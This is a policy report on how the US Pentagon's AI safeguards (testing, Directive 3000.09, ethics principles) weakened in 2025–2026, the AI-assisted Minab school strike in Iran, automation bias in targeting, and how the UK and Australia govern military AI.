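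In 2022 the Pentagon published guidance on applying its AI ethics principles, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned tasks to specific offices. In November 2023 its Chief Digital and AI Office released an optional toolkit that helps project teams check their work against the principles.

The 2023 directive gave the principles more force, but only for weapons. It requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles, so officials reviewing a weapon have grounds to reject one that nobody can audit or switch off. Software that only recommends targets generally doesn't go through that review.

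### A smaller test office

Independent testing has the firmest legal basis of the Pentagon's safeguards, but the office that oversees it still lost most of its workforce. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 government staff and about 80 contractors to 46 people, the reduction of nearly 74 percent that Steckler describes. If the office still had to oversee the 268 weapons systems that Toh and Ayoub counted, its staffing fell from about two people for every three systems to about one for every six.

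Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant and not required by statute. His argument has some basis, since the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations. These run most of the tests, while the central office oversees them and reports to Congress. In his view, he had removed a layer of supervision and left the testing alone. But each service wants its own programmes to succeed, which is why Congress created an independent office.

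The law entitles the director to enough staff to do the job but doesn't set a staff number or a budget for the office. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The strategy memorandum of January 2026

The six-page strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 affects almost every safeguard described so far. In its best-known sentence, he asked staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

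Hegseth did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean getting a system to pursue the goals that people intended. Managers also use it to mean agreement between offices, and the surrounding sentences in the memorandum are about cycle times and adoption rates. If he meant agreement, he was telling staff not to wait until every office, including those that test and certify, was satisfied.

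On either reading, he ranked two risks for every use of AI at once, without estimating either. His ranking makes sense for a tool that summarises supply reports, where a mistake does little harm. But one of the strategy's seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Mistakes there could be fatal, and delay might be too, so the ranking should depend on the system.

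The Department of War memorandum also changes what officials get credit for. Besides reporting monthly on pace, the Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how much AI systems are used and how much they help the mission, and the Pentagon will base future funding mainly on those results. Measuring mission impact might capture some failures, but the memorandum does not require anyone to count errors or near misses. An official who refuses to share data must justify the refusal within seven days, but no comparable duty applies to fielding a system early.

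Hegseth has set a 30-day target for deploying new models, arguing that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day" and that troops should not have to use old ones. The target is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so it will affect which suppliers win contracts. Courtney says security authorisation alone takes three to six months or longer, so it would have to become several times faster to meet the target.

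Slow updates can kill people. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran ten days after its release, one day after a deadly missile strike there. But that update fixed a known fault and left the rest of the system in place. A new language model replaces the old one entirely and may have different faults, so earlier test results no longer apply. If the model is part of an autonomous weapon, the 2023 directive requires new tests, and 30 days is very little time for them.

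The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute, might be able to exempt a weapon from the directive altogether. But only the deputy secretary can grant the directive's own waiver, so a lawyer could argue that the board has no power over it. There is no public sign that the board has tried to grant such an exemption.

The board also concentrates authority in the under secretary for research and engineering, who sets it up, supervises the office that has to speed up adoption, and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins. Under the directive, either of the other two could still stop the weapon.

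The any-lawful-use order, which the Pentagon was enforcing against Anthropic within weeks, removes limits set by suppliers but leaves the Pentagon's own in place. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy never mentions the ethical principles but does not explicitly rescind the policy on human control over weapons, which might confuse commanders. The order matters most if that policy later changes, because a supplier can hold the Pentagon to a limit in a contract, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without outside approval.

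Hegseth put the order under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", in a passage on what responsible AI should mean. He also banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. The ban need not conflict with the principle of equity, because correcting a system that mistakes one ethnic group for insurgents more often than another makes it more accurate. But an engineer who proposes the correction may now worry that it will look like ideological tuning.

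Hegseth's last order in that passage, which could prove the most important, was for the Chief Digital and AI Office to make sure that all existing AI policy guidance agrees with the memorandum. He set no deadline and named no documents. The office wrote the responsible AI toolkit and can change it alone, but the directive on autonomous weapons belongs to the under secretary for policy, who would have to take part in any rewrite.

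### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main reason is that it believes it is in a race. Hegseth expects AI to redefine warfare within a decade and thinks the United States has advantages no rival can match, including its AI companies and two decades of combat data. He considers many existing rules "vestiges of legacy information technology and modes of warfare", and he wants small teams to try things out with troops and improve them within days.

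In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He also argues that competitors are using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can make operations more precise and spare civilians.

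Some of these arguments are persuasive. The Fire Scout helicopter took seven years from contract to clearance, and a rule that many officials mistake for a ban can prevent good uses as well as bad ones. But if testing is too slow, the obvious remedy is more testers and better test ranges. Hegseth instead cut the central office's testing staff by about three-quarters, which makes sense only if most of their work added nothing. The Pentagon has offered little public evidence of that.

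### The president's June directive

Trump's June directive applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and it replaces a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. It mostly takes the same approach as Hegseth's strategy. Trump wants agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay" and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy.

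He also restored some of what Hegseth had left out. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it rigorously. The directive defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary, which is close to the 2020 principle that AI should be governable. The requirements for reliability and accountable commanders also resemble the older principles. The directive replaces equity with a ban on embedding "ideological bias". It has no close equivalent to traceability, the principle that experts should understand a system and be able to audit it, as investigators would need to do after an accident.

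Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps safety because a supplier can't quietly replace a model that testers have approved. But a supplier that finds a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it, and one that discovers abuse will find it harder to withdraw.

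The directive gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also calls for a test range, if Congress funds it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the policy as a way to give troops the best systems while making sure they use them responsibly.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service". The memorandum's wording partly supports this criticism, because its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" doesn't cover records that agencies can lawfully buy. Like most presidential memoranda, it also gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

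### Whether the principles and the directive still apply

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the directive every year after that. He required the new version to respect the chain of command and agree with the rest of his policy, but did not otherwise say what should change.

A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops. A weapon fielded too quickly might hit friendly forces or civilians in a country that hosts US bases, and that country might close the bases or its airspace. Gallego thought an enemy might even manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident. He asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone assigned to preventing civilian harm.

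Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a limited update to the definitions, because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definitions determine which weapons get the extra review, so a narrower definition could exempt many systems even if the review stayed the same.

The update was due on 3 September 2026, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. The 2023 directive is probably still in force, because Trump ordered an update rather than a repeal, and a missed deadline does not cancel the existing text. This is awkward for programme managers, who must follow rules that the president has told the Pentagon to change.

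The 2020 principles are probably also still in force. Neither Hegseth's strategy nor Trump's directive mentions them, and nobody has publicly withdrawn them. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the principles, and the Congressional Research Service still described that requirement as current policy in March 2026. As long as the directive stands, the principles bind the people who build and review AI weapons.

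Outside weapons, the principles have much less effect. Evaluators using the Pentagon's AI testing manual are supposed to consider them, but the manual doesn't cover language models. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which should promote the principles, has orders to align its guidance with a strategy that omits them. An official who wanted to delay a language model because nobody could audit it could still cite the 2020 principles, but would have trouble finding a superior to back the decision.

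### What Congress may make law

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon, mainly through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy and authorises spending. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for fiscal 2027 that would write much of the directive into law.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out what that involves. People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon must have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records could have helped investigators of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

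The draft would also make the senior review a legal requirement and have the Pentagon collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't include the ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic bills.

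Most of the text came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, contributed a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Both parties may have supported the draft partly because it would prohibit little. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

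None of this is law yet. In late October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, and the House released a version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences, so it was unclear whether the Senate's AI rules would become law.

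The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does address some of the institutions involved. It has sections on the deputy directors of the operational test office and on access to the office's annual reports. Another section would give a legal basis to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which absorbed the board that proposed the ethical principles.

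### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that the Senate committee's draft called for a new robotic warfare command under a four-star general. On 30 September, Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

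Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, civilian harm or reviews under Directive 3000.09.

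The command may still follow them. A single headquarters could apply the same standards to every drone and collect reports of failures that the services now keep to themselves. But the Pentagon wants to give the command some of the powers of an armed service, perhaps including the power to buy equipment. A commander with a mission to build quickly would then also be responsible for using what the command built, so somebody independent would need to check it.

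A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which gives legislators a chance to attach conditions. The planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the Pentagon might be able to set up part of the command without that authorisation. Funding is less certain, because the start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass, as Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

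### Statute, money and leadership

| Safeguard | Legal basis | Who can change it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent operational testing of major programmes | Statute | Congress | In force, with about a quarter of its former staff |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Secretary or deputy secretary | Probably in force, with a rewrite overdue |
| The five ethical principles | Pentagon policy | Secretary | Probably in force, but absent from the current strategy |
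| Responsible AI toolkit | Voluntary guidance | Chief Digital and AI Office | Must agree with the January memorandum |
| Limits in suppliers' usage policies | Contract | Supplier and Pentagon | The Pentagon refuses them in new contracts |

The law partly explains this pattern. The operational test director still has to approve test plans and report to Congress, and neither Hegseth nor the Barrier Removal Board can waive those requirements. But the law doesn't protect the staff who carry out this work, so a director with 46 people can still sign every required document while reading fewer of them closely.

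A shortage of money explains very little of the staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office. The Pentagon's budget grew by more than 13 percent in 2026, and the office is a tiny part of it. Pentagon leaders could have afforded to keep the testers and chose not to. Funding matters mainly because leaders can use it to weaken an office they have no power to abolish.

Leadership is the best explanation. The laws were the same under Hegseth's predecessors, who wrote the toolkit and revised the directive, and rivalry with China was already intense. The contrast has limits. The Biden administration also called for rapid adoption of commercial AI in its 2023 strategy and added no major limits when it revised the directive, but it did not tell officials to treat testing as a "blocker".

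Earlier leaders also made the reversal easy by putting their commitments into policies and voluntary guidance. They could write these quickly, without a vote in Congress, but their successors could set them aside just as quickly. The Senate committee's draft would fix this for autonomous weapons, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. But the draft would rely on the operational test office to make sure the weapons work as expected against a real enemy, and the Pentagon proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

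## What military AI use in combat shows about avoiding errors

If wanting to avoid unintended harm makes armed forces careful, that care should be visible in war. The best-documented test so far is the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, in which the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. On the first day, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

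### Where people decide

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The table shows how a strike moves through the system. It is based mainly on Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Palantir documents and Pentagon demonstrations.

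| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages on one map | Analysts search the map and question it |
| Detection | Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets | Analysts check the labels |
| Listing | Sorts targets by type, such as missile batteries, and ranks them by importance | Commanders set the criteria and choose a target |
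| Matching | Ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | A user picks one and orders the strike |
| Aftermath | Shows video of the result, reviews damage reports and produces new lists | Users monitor the effects |

A real strike involves more people than a demonstration. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an imagined example of a similar system in which an authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the expected harm to civilians before anyone fires. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, has confirmed that humans make the final decision to strike.

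The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less clear. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that, according to US officials, Claude does not directly create targets, while The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Both could be true if Claude mostly sorts and ranks sites that analysts or other software have already found. An intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that image recognition had raised the system's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

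### The pace of the Iran campaign

According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS considers ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the system. Stanley also wrote that the time needed to coordinate targeting fell from weeks to hours, so the two figures presumably describe different steps. Neither figure measures how long a person spends checking a target. Planners can also prepare a list of buildings months before a war, so a fast first day does not prove that they checked each building in a hurry.

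The Pentagon could have used some of the time it saved to check targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army unit using the system needed about 20 people to match the output of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. If each target in Iran had taken an analyst two hours to verify, checking 342 targets a day would have required about 86 analysts working eight-hour shifts, a small fraction of the 2003 team. Some sites would have taken much longer, particularly if analysts needed new images, but a shortage of staff time does not seem a good excuse for leaving old records unchecked.

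### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian military compound. Over the years it gained separate walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible in satellite images, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). US databases still listed the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

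The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target records against newer imagery. But the record named Iran's navy as the occupant, and the navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the records.

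The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets also contained repeated general alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. If it is accurate, the Pentagon had the information it needed to prevent the deaths, as the Army did before the Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991.

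Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, and by 11 March *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) was describing a "targeting error". In the third stage, analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. One of them thought that leaders were afraid of the result. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted President Trump about the damage from strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its director later lost his job.

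A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that an independent investigation by a general from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage. The general submitted findings in April, but Central Command held on to them. The official said this was because it needed to examine failures that went back years. Central Command also let only a few officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran might have learned from them.

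In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The death toll is also uncertain. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. The mission also saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

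### What is known about AI's part

Officials' accounts of AI's role have changed. Klare recounts that in March they told the New York Times the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigation had identified heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. Chennamkulath's summary of the report attributes the account to officials familiar with the inquiry. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

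If so, the software passed on a false record rather than creating one. The record had been wrong for years, and an officer working from a printed list could have approved the same building. It is still unclear whether Maven showed its users the alerts about old data, whether any image-recognition model examined the playground, or how long the person who approved the strike looked at the file. No public evidence so far shows that Claude helped select the school.

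AI may have contributed by making it possible to strike so many places so soon, which left less time to examine each one. But commanders decided how many targets to hit on the first day, and they did not have to use the software's full speed. They reportedly also decided to ignore the alerts.

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that is not very reassuring, because the human decision was supposed to catch this kind of error.

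### A rule for weapons that leaves out advice

The Pentagon requires a senior review for autonomous weapons, but this does not cover the Maven Smart System because a person orders each attack. An image-recognition model would normally need the review if it were aboard a drone that attacks on its own, but not if it marked possible targets on an analyst's screen, even if the analyst accepted nearly all of them.

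Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this gap rests on the mistaken assumption that advice doesn't affect human judgment. In their view, a ranked list already shapes what an officer considers. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support, name one accountable person for each engagement, and have people review every AI-generated target at each stage. They would also require records of how the system reached its recommendation.

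Some members of Congress also want to close the gap. A provision in the House's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines might not have saved the school, since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had. A rule against approving any target with an expired record unless a named officer accepts the risk in writing would have been harder to ignore.

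### Why an approver may defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own checks, and even diligent people can develop it. Suppose one in every 500 recommendations is wrong and an officer reviews 50 a day. The officer will see a wrong one about every ten working days, and the other 499 checks will seem like a waste of time. If the commander wants more targets by the evening, the checks are easy to shorten.

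Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the system may also combine several steps of analysis into a single recommendation, so an officer who doubts the answer cannot easily tell which step to question. People also tend to accept advice that fits what they already believe, for example that a building inside an old naval compound is probably naval. Over time, officers who rarely do the analysis themselves may lose the skill to notice when it is wrong.

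In CNN's account of Minab, commanders accepted a computer record that named a military target but disregarded computer alerts that the record might be out of date. Automation bias does not fully explain this, because they seem to have trusted the computer when it let them go faster and overruled it when it would have slowed them down. Better training about the limits of AI would do little to change that, because the commanders themselves wanted to move fast.

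### The September hearing and the view from the ranks

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was probably the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. That notice lists five witnesses, including people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The hearing therefore recorded the critics' case without a response from the people who run the system.

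CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that people concerned about military AI misunderstand the human oversight and accountability frameworks that Pentagon staff already use to guard against catastrophic risks. Those frameworks exist, and Central Command's own staff traced the Minab strike to the United States within days. But oversight after a strike is a poor substitute for oversight beforehand, particularly when the findings are not released.

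Senior officers are enthusiastic about AI in general but more careful about letting it kill. Cooper said in March that AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, can imagine AI choosing targets, but told a conference in Tampa that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", Sentinel Colorado reported. Bradley's condition is close to what safety researchers ask for, but commanders can become confident without good evidence, after a long run of strikes that nobody examined.

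### Drone boats that stopped

Physical machines tend to fail more visibly than targeting software. In May 2025, more than a dozen Navy drone boats running Anduril software stopped responding and sat idle during a test off California, the Wall Street Journal reported that November. Sailors warned of safety violations and a risk to life. Reuters reported that in a separate test that summer, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and jumped over its deck.

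Anduril replied that it tests constantly and fails often, and that such failures are a normal part of developing weapons. This defence is partly fair, because tests are meant to find faults before combat, and a boat that stops when its software malfunctions is safer than one that carries on. But the sailors' complaint was more serious, because a test that endangers its own crews is badly run even if it finds faults.

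The boats also help explain why the Navy's interest in working equipment does not automatically extend to accurate targeting. When the boats stopped, everyone present could see it, and sailors had to deal with them. But a false entry in a target list looks the same as a true one, the missile works as designed, and the people who suffer are in another country.

### Whether AI can reduce civilian harm

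The argument that AI can spare civilians rests partly on the time it could save analysts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer in March that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that collects the data could give them far more time to check whether a building's database entry is still accurate. It could also do some of the checking by comparing each entry with recent images and flagging changes, such as a new playground.

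Central Command appears to have learned this lesson. After Minab, it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible use of AI and suggests that the command wanted to avoid another such strike. It is too early to know whether it works. An AI-generated warning will be no more useful than the earlier alerts if commanders can bypass it just as easily.

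There is little evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths so far. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions without sacrificing judgment, but gives no figures on civilian harm. Stanley told Congress that AI is often more accurate than any analyst alone, but also gave no figures. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The models have probably improved since then, but even one that identified every object correctly might not have helped at Minab, where the question was what the building was used for.

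A lower error rate might not mean fewer errors. For example, if people working without AI struck 100 targets a day and chose the wrong site once in 500 strikes (both rates are invented), they would make about eight such mistakes over 38 days. If AI halved the error rate but allowed 13,000 strikes in the same period, there would be 13. This comparison is fair if speed mainly led commanders to strike places they would otherwise have left alone, but unfair to AI if the slower force would eventually have hit the same 13,000 places or if the faster campaign shortened the war. Steckler notes that it was difficult to turn the scale of the bombing in Iran into favourable strategic results, which makes the extra strikes harder to justify.

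To find out which is happening, the Pentagon would need staff to count mistaken strikes and work out their causes. It had planned for this as part of an overhaul of how the military protects civilians, but Trump administration officials sidelined the overhaul in 2025, ProPublica reported. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the department had begun to shut down its civilian harm programme even though the law required it to keep one. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that members of Congress told the Army's leaders at a hearing in May 2026 that this was illegal.

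## How other countries' armed forces and alliances govern AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that officials call JSP 936, covers software that only recommends targets, unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A ministry team that builds or buys decision-support software must assess its risks and get approval from someone senior enough to give it. JSP 936 is probably the most detailed AI procedure that any American ally has published, so it is a good test of whether other countries have built safeguards that work.

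### From risk rating to approval in Britain

JSP 936 uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for good practice. Unlike the Pentagon's AI testing manual, it covers language models as well as older kinds of AI such as image recognition. It leaves out search engines and low-risk office tools.

A British team that wants software to rank possible targets for a commander to approve must start by getting legal advice and identifying everyone the software could affect, including civilians and the targets themselves. It must then assess the ethical risks against five principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The team gives the project one of five risk ratings based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and the rating determines who must approve it.

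| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole department, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Projects normally reach the top of the ministry because they are expensive or could disrupt its work, but under JSP 936 cheap software can also do so because of ethical risk alone. If the risk is that high and the software contributes to the use of force, is novel or is contentious, the team must also refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit.

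The main weakness is that the rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if all safeguards are "working as intended". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gets one recommendation in 500 wrong and that human reviewers are supposed to catch nine out of ten of these errors. Over 13,000 recommendations, the team would expect two or three wrongful strikes. If hurried reviewers caught nothing, there would be 26, but the project's rating would have been based on the smaller figure. JSP 936 advises but does not require teams to have an expert check AI output that informs risky decisions, and to identify other sources that an operator could compare with the AI's advice.

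The testing rules in JSP 936 are stricter. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a different team uses the verification data to check the finished model. Testers must try unusual cases and show that the system behaves safely when given inputs it was not designed for. Once the system is in use, staff must monitor its performance. If it goes outside acceptable limits, they must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This goes further than the Pentagon's principle that AI should be governable, which calls for systems that people can switch off but does not specify when they must do so.

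Much of this is flexible. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if it assesses and manages the extra risk. Senior officers may trade ethical risks against military need. The covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. JSP 936 also does not list forbidden systems, on the grounds that acceptability depends on how a system works, not what it does. The ministry thinks that most ideas, presumably including most autonomous weapons, could be made acceptable with enough "meaningful human control".

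*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that nobody has set measurable criteria for what counts as "meaningful" when events move fast or many people share control. It still considers the British framework a stronger foundation than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, although neither explains how its principles apply to weapons that keep adapting.

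JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, but it is not a statute, so a later government could rewrite it as easily as Hegseth can rewrite the Pentagon's policies. Each defence organisation's board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the same civil servant who approves the riskiest projects. The Pentagon's test director, by contrast, also reports to Congress.

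### What British officials have done so far

The first public evidence of practice is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first round of those annual statements. By October 2025, 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. But the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage", and the officers agreed in their statements that the biggest problem was a shortage of qualified experts. Before the directive came out, the ministry's ethics panel had heard a similar point that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to allow for skills and technical checks, according to its minutes from 24 May 2024.

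The senior officers for responsible AI are responsible for making sure that competent people test and certify systems, but do not do this work themselves. Their job is difficult if there are too few competent people. They also lead the organisations that want the technology. JSP 936 recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects, but does not require one.

*Laying the Groundwork* does not state how many systems received each rating or whether anyone refused or halted a system. It is therefore unclear whether the procedure has improved several systems and stopped a bad one, or whether teams have mostly filled in forms. The effect of the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons is similarly unclear. Outsiders also cannot check the ratings, because the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, the second part of *JSP 936*, was not public when a website developed with the ministry's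 research laboratory described it.

A June 2026 review by Cockburn and Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive's requirements, including evidence management and how people work with AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a 2026 handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that guides developers through a system's life and indicates what evidence the ministry expects.

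Faster buying will strain the procedure further. Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of six and a half years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). The ministry has also launched an AI Model Arena, where it tests models in realistic missions, including against deliberate interference, before buying them. The arena is a sensible way to test models quickly, but it is still a pilot.

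CSIS also points out that the contracts barely reflect the directive. Officials must monitor how an AI system performs, but their standard terms do not oblige suppliers to help. Those terms deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and do not properly cover training data or a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A British team could therefore be clearly required to investigate a model that has started to fail without having a right to the information it would need.

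The Pentagon had experienced testers but cut most of them, whereas Britain's Ministry of Defence is still looking for people who can apply the demanding rules it has written.

### Australia, France and NATO

In August 2021, CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) compared what American allies had published on the ethics of military AI. Stanley-Lockman considered the views of France and Australia "articulated", those of the UK and Canada "emerging", and those of Germany and the Netherlands "nascent". The United States was then the only country that had formally adopted ethical principles for defence. The categories reflected how much each country had made public, which turned out to be a poor guide to who would write detailed rules first, as Britain has since overtaken France and Australia.

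Australia's early documents were elaborate, but they were not necessarily official policy. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), released in March, now applies to every stage of a system's life. The department's summary, *Artificial intelligence*, commits it to obeying domestic and international law, controlling AI according to its risks, and keeping individuals accountable for decisions that AI informs. Individual accountability is a good principle for a case like Minab, where responsibility was spread among analysts, commanders and the keepers of a database, but it will help only if the department decides before an operation who is accountable. It is too early to judge how well the policy works.

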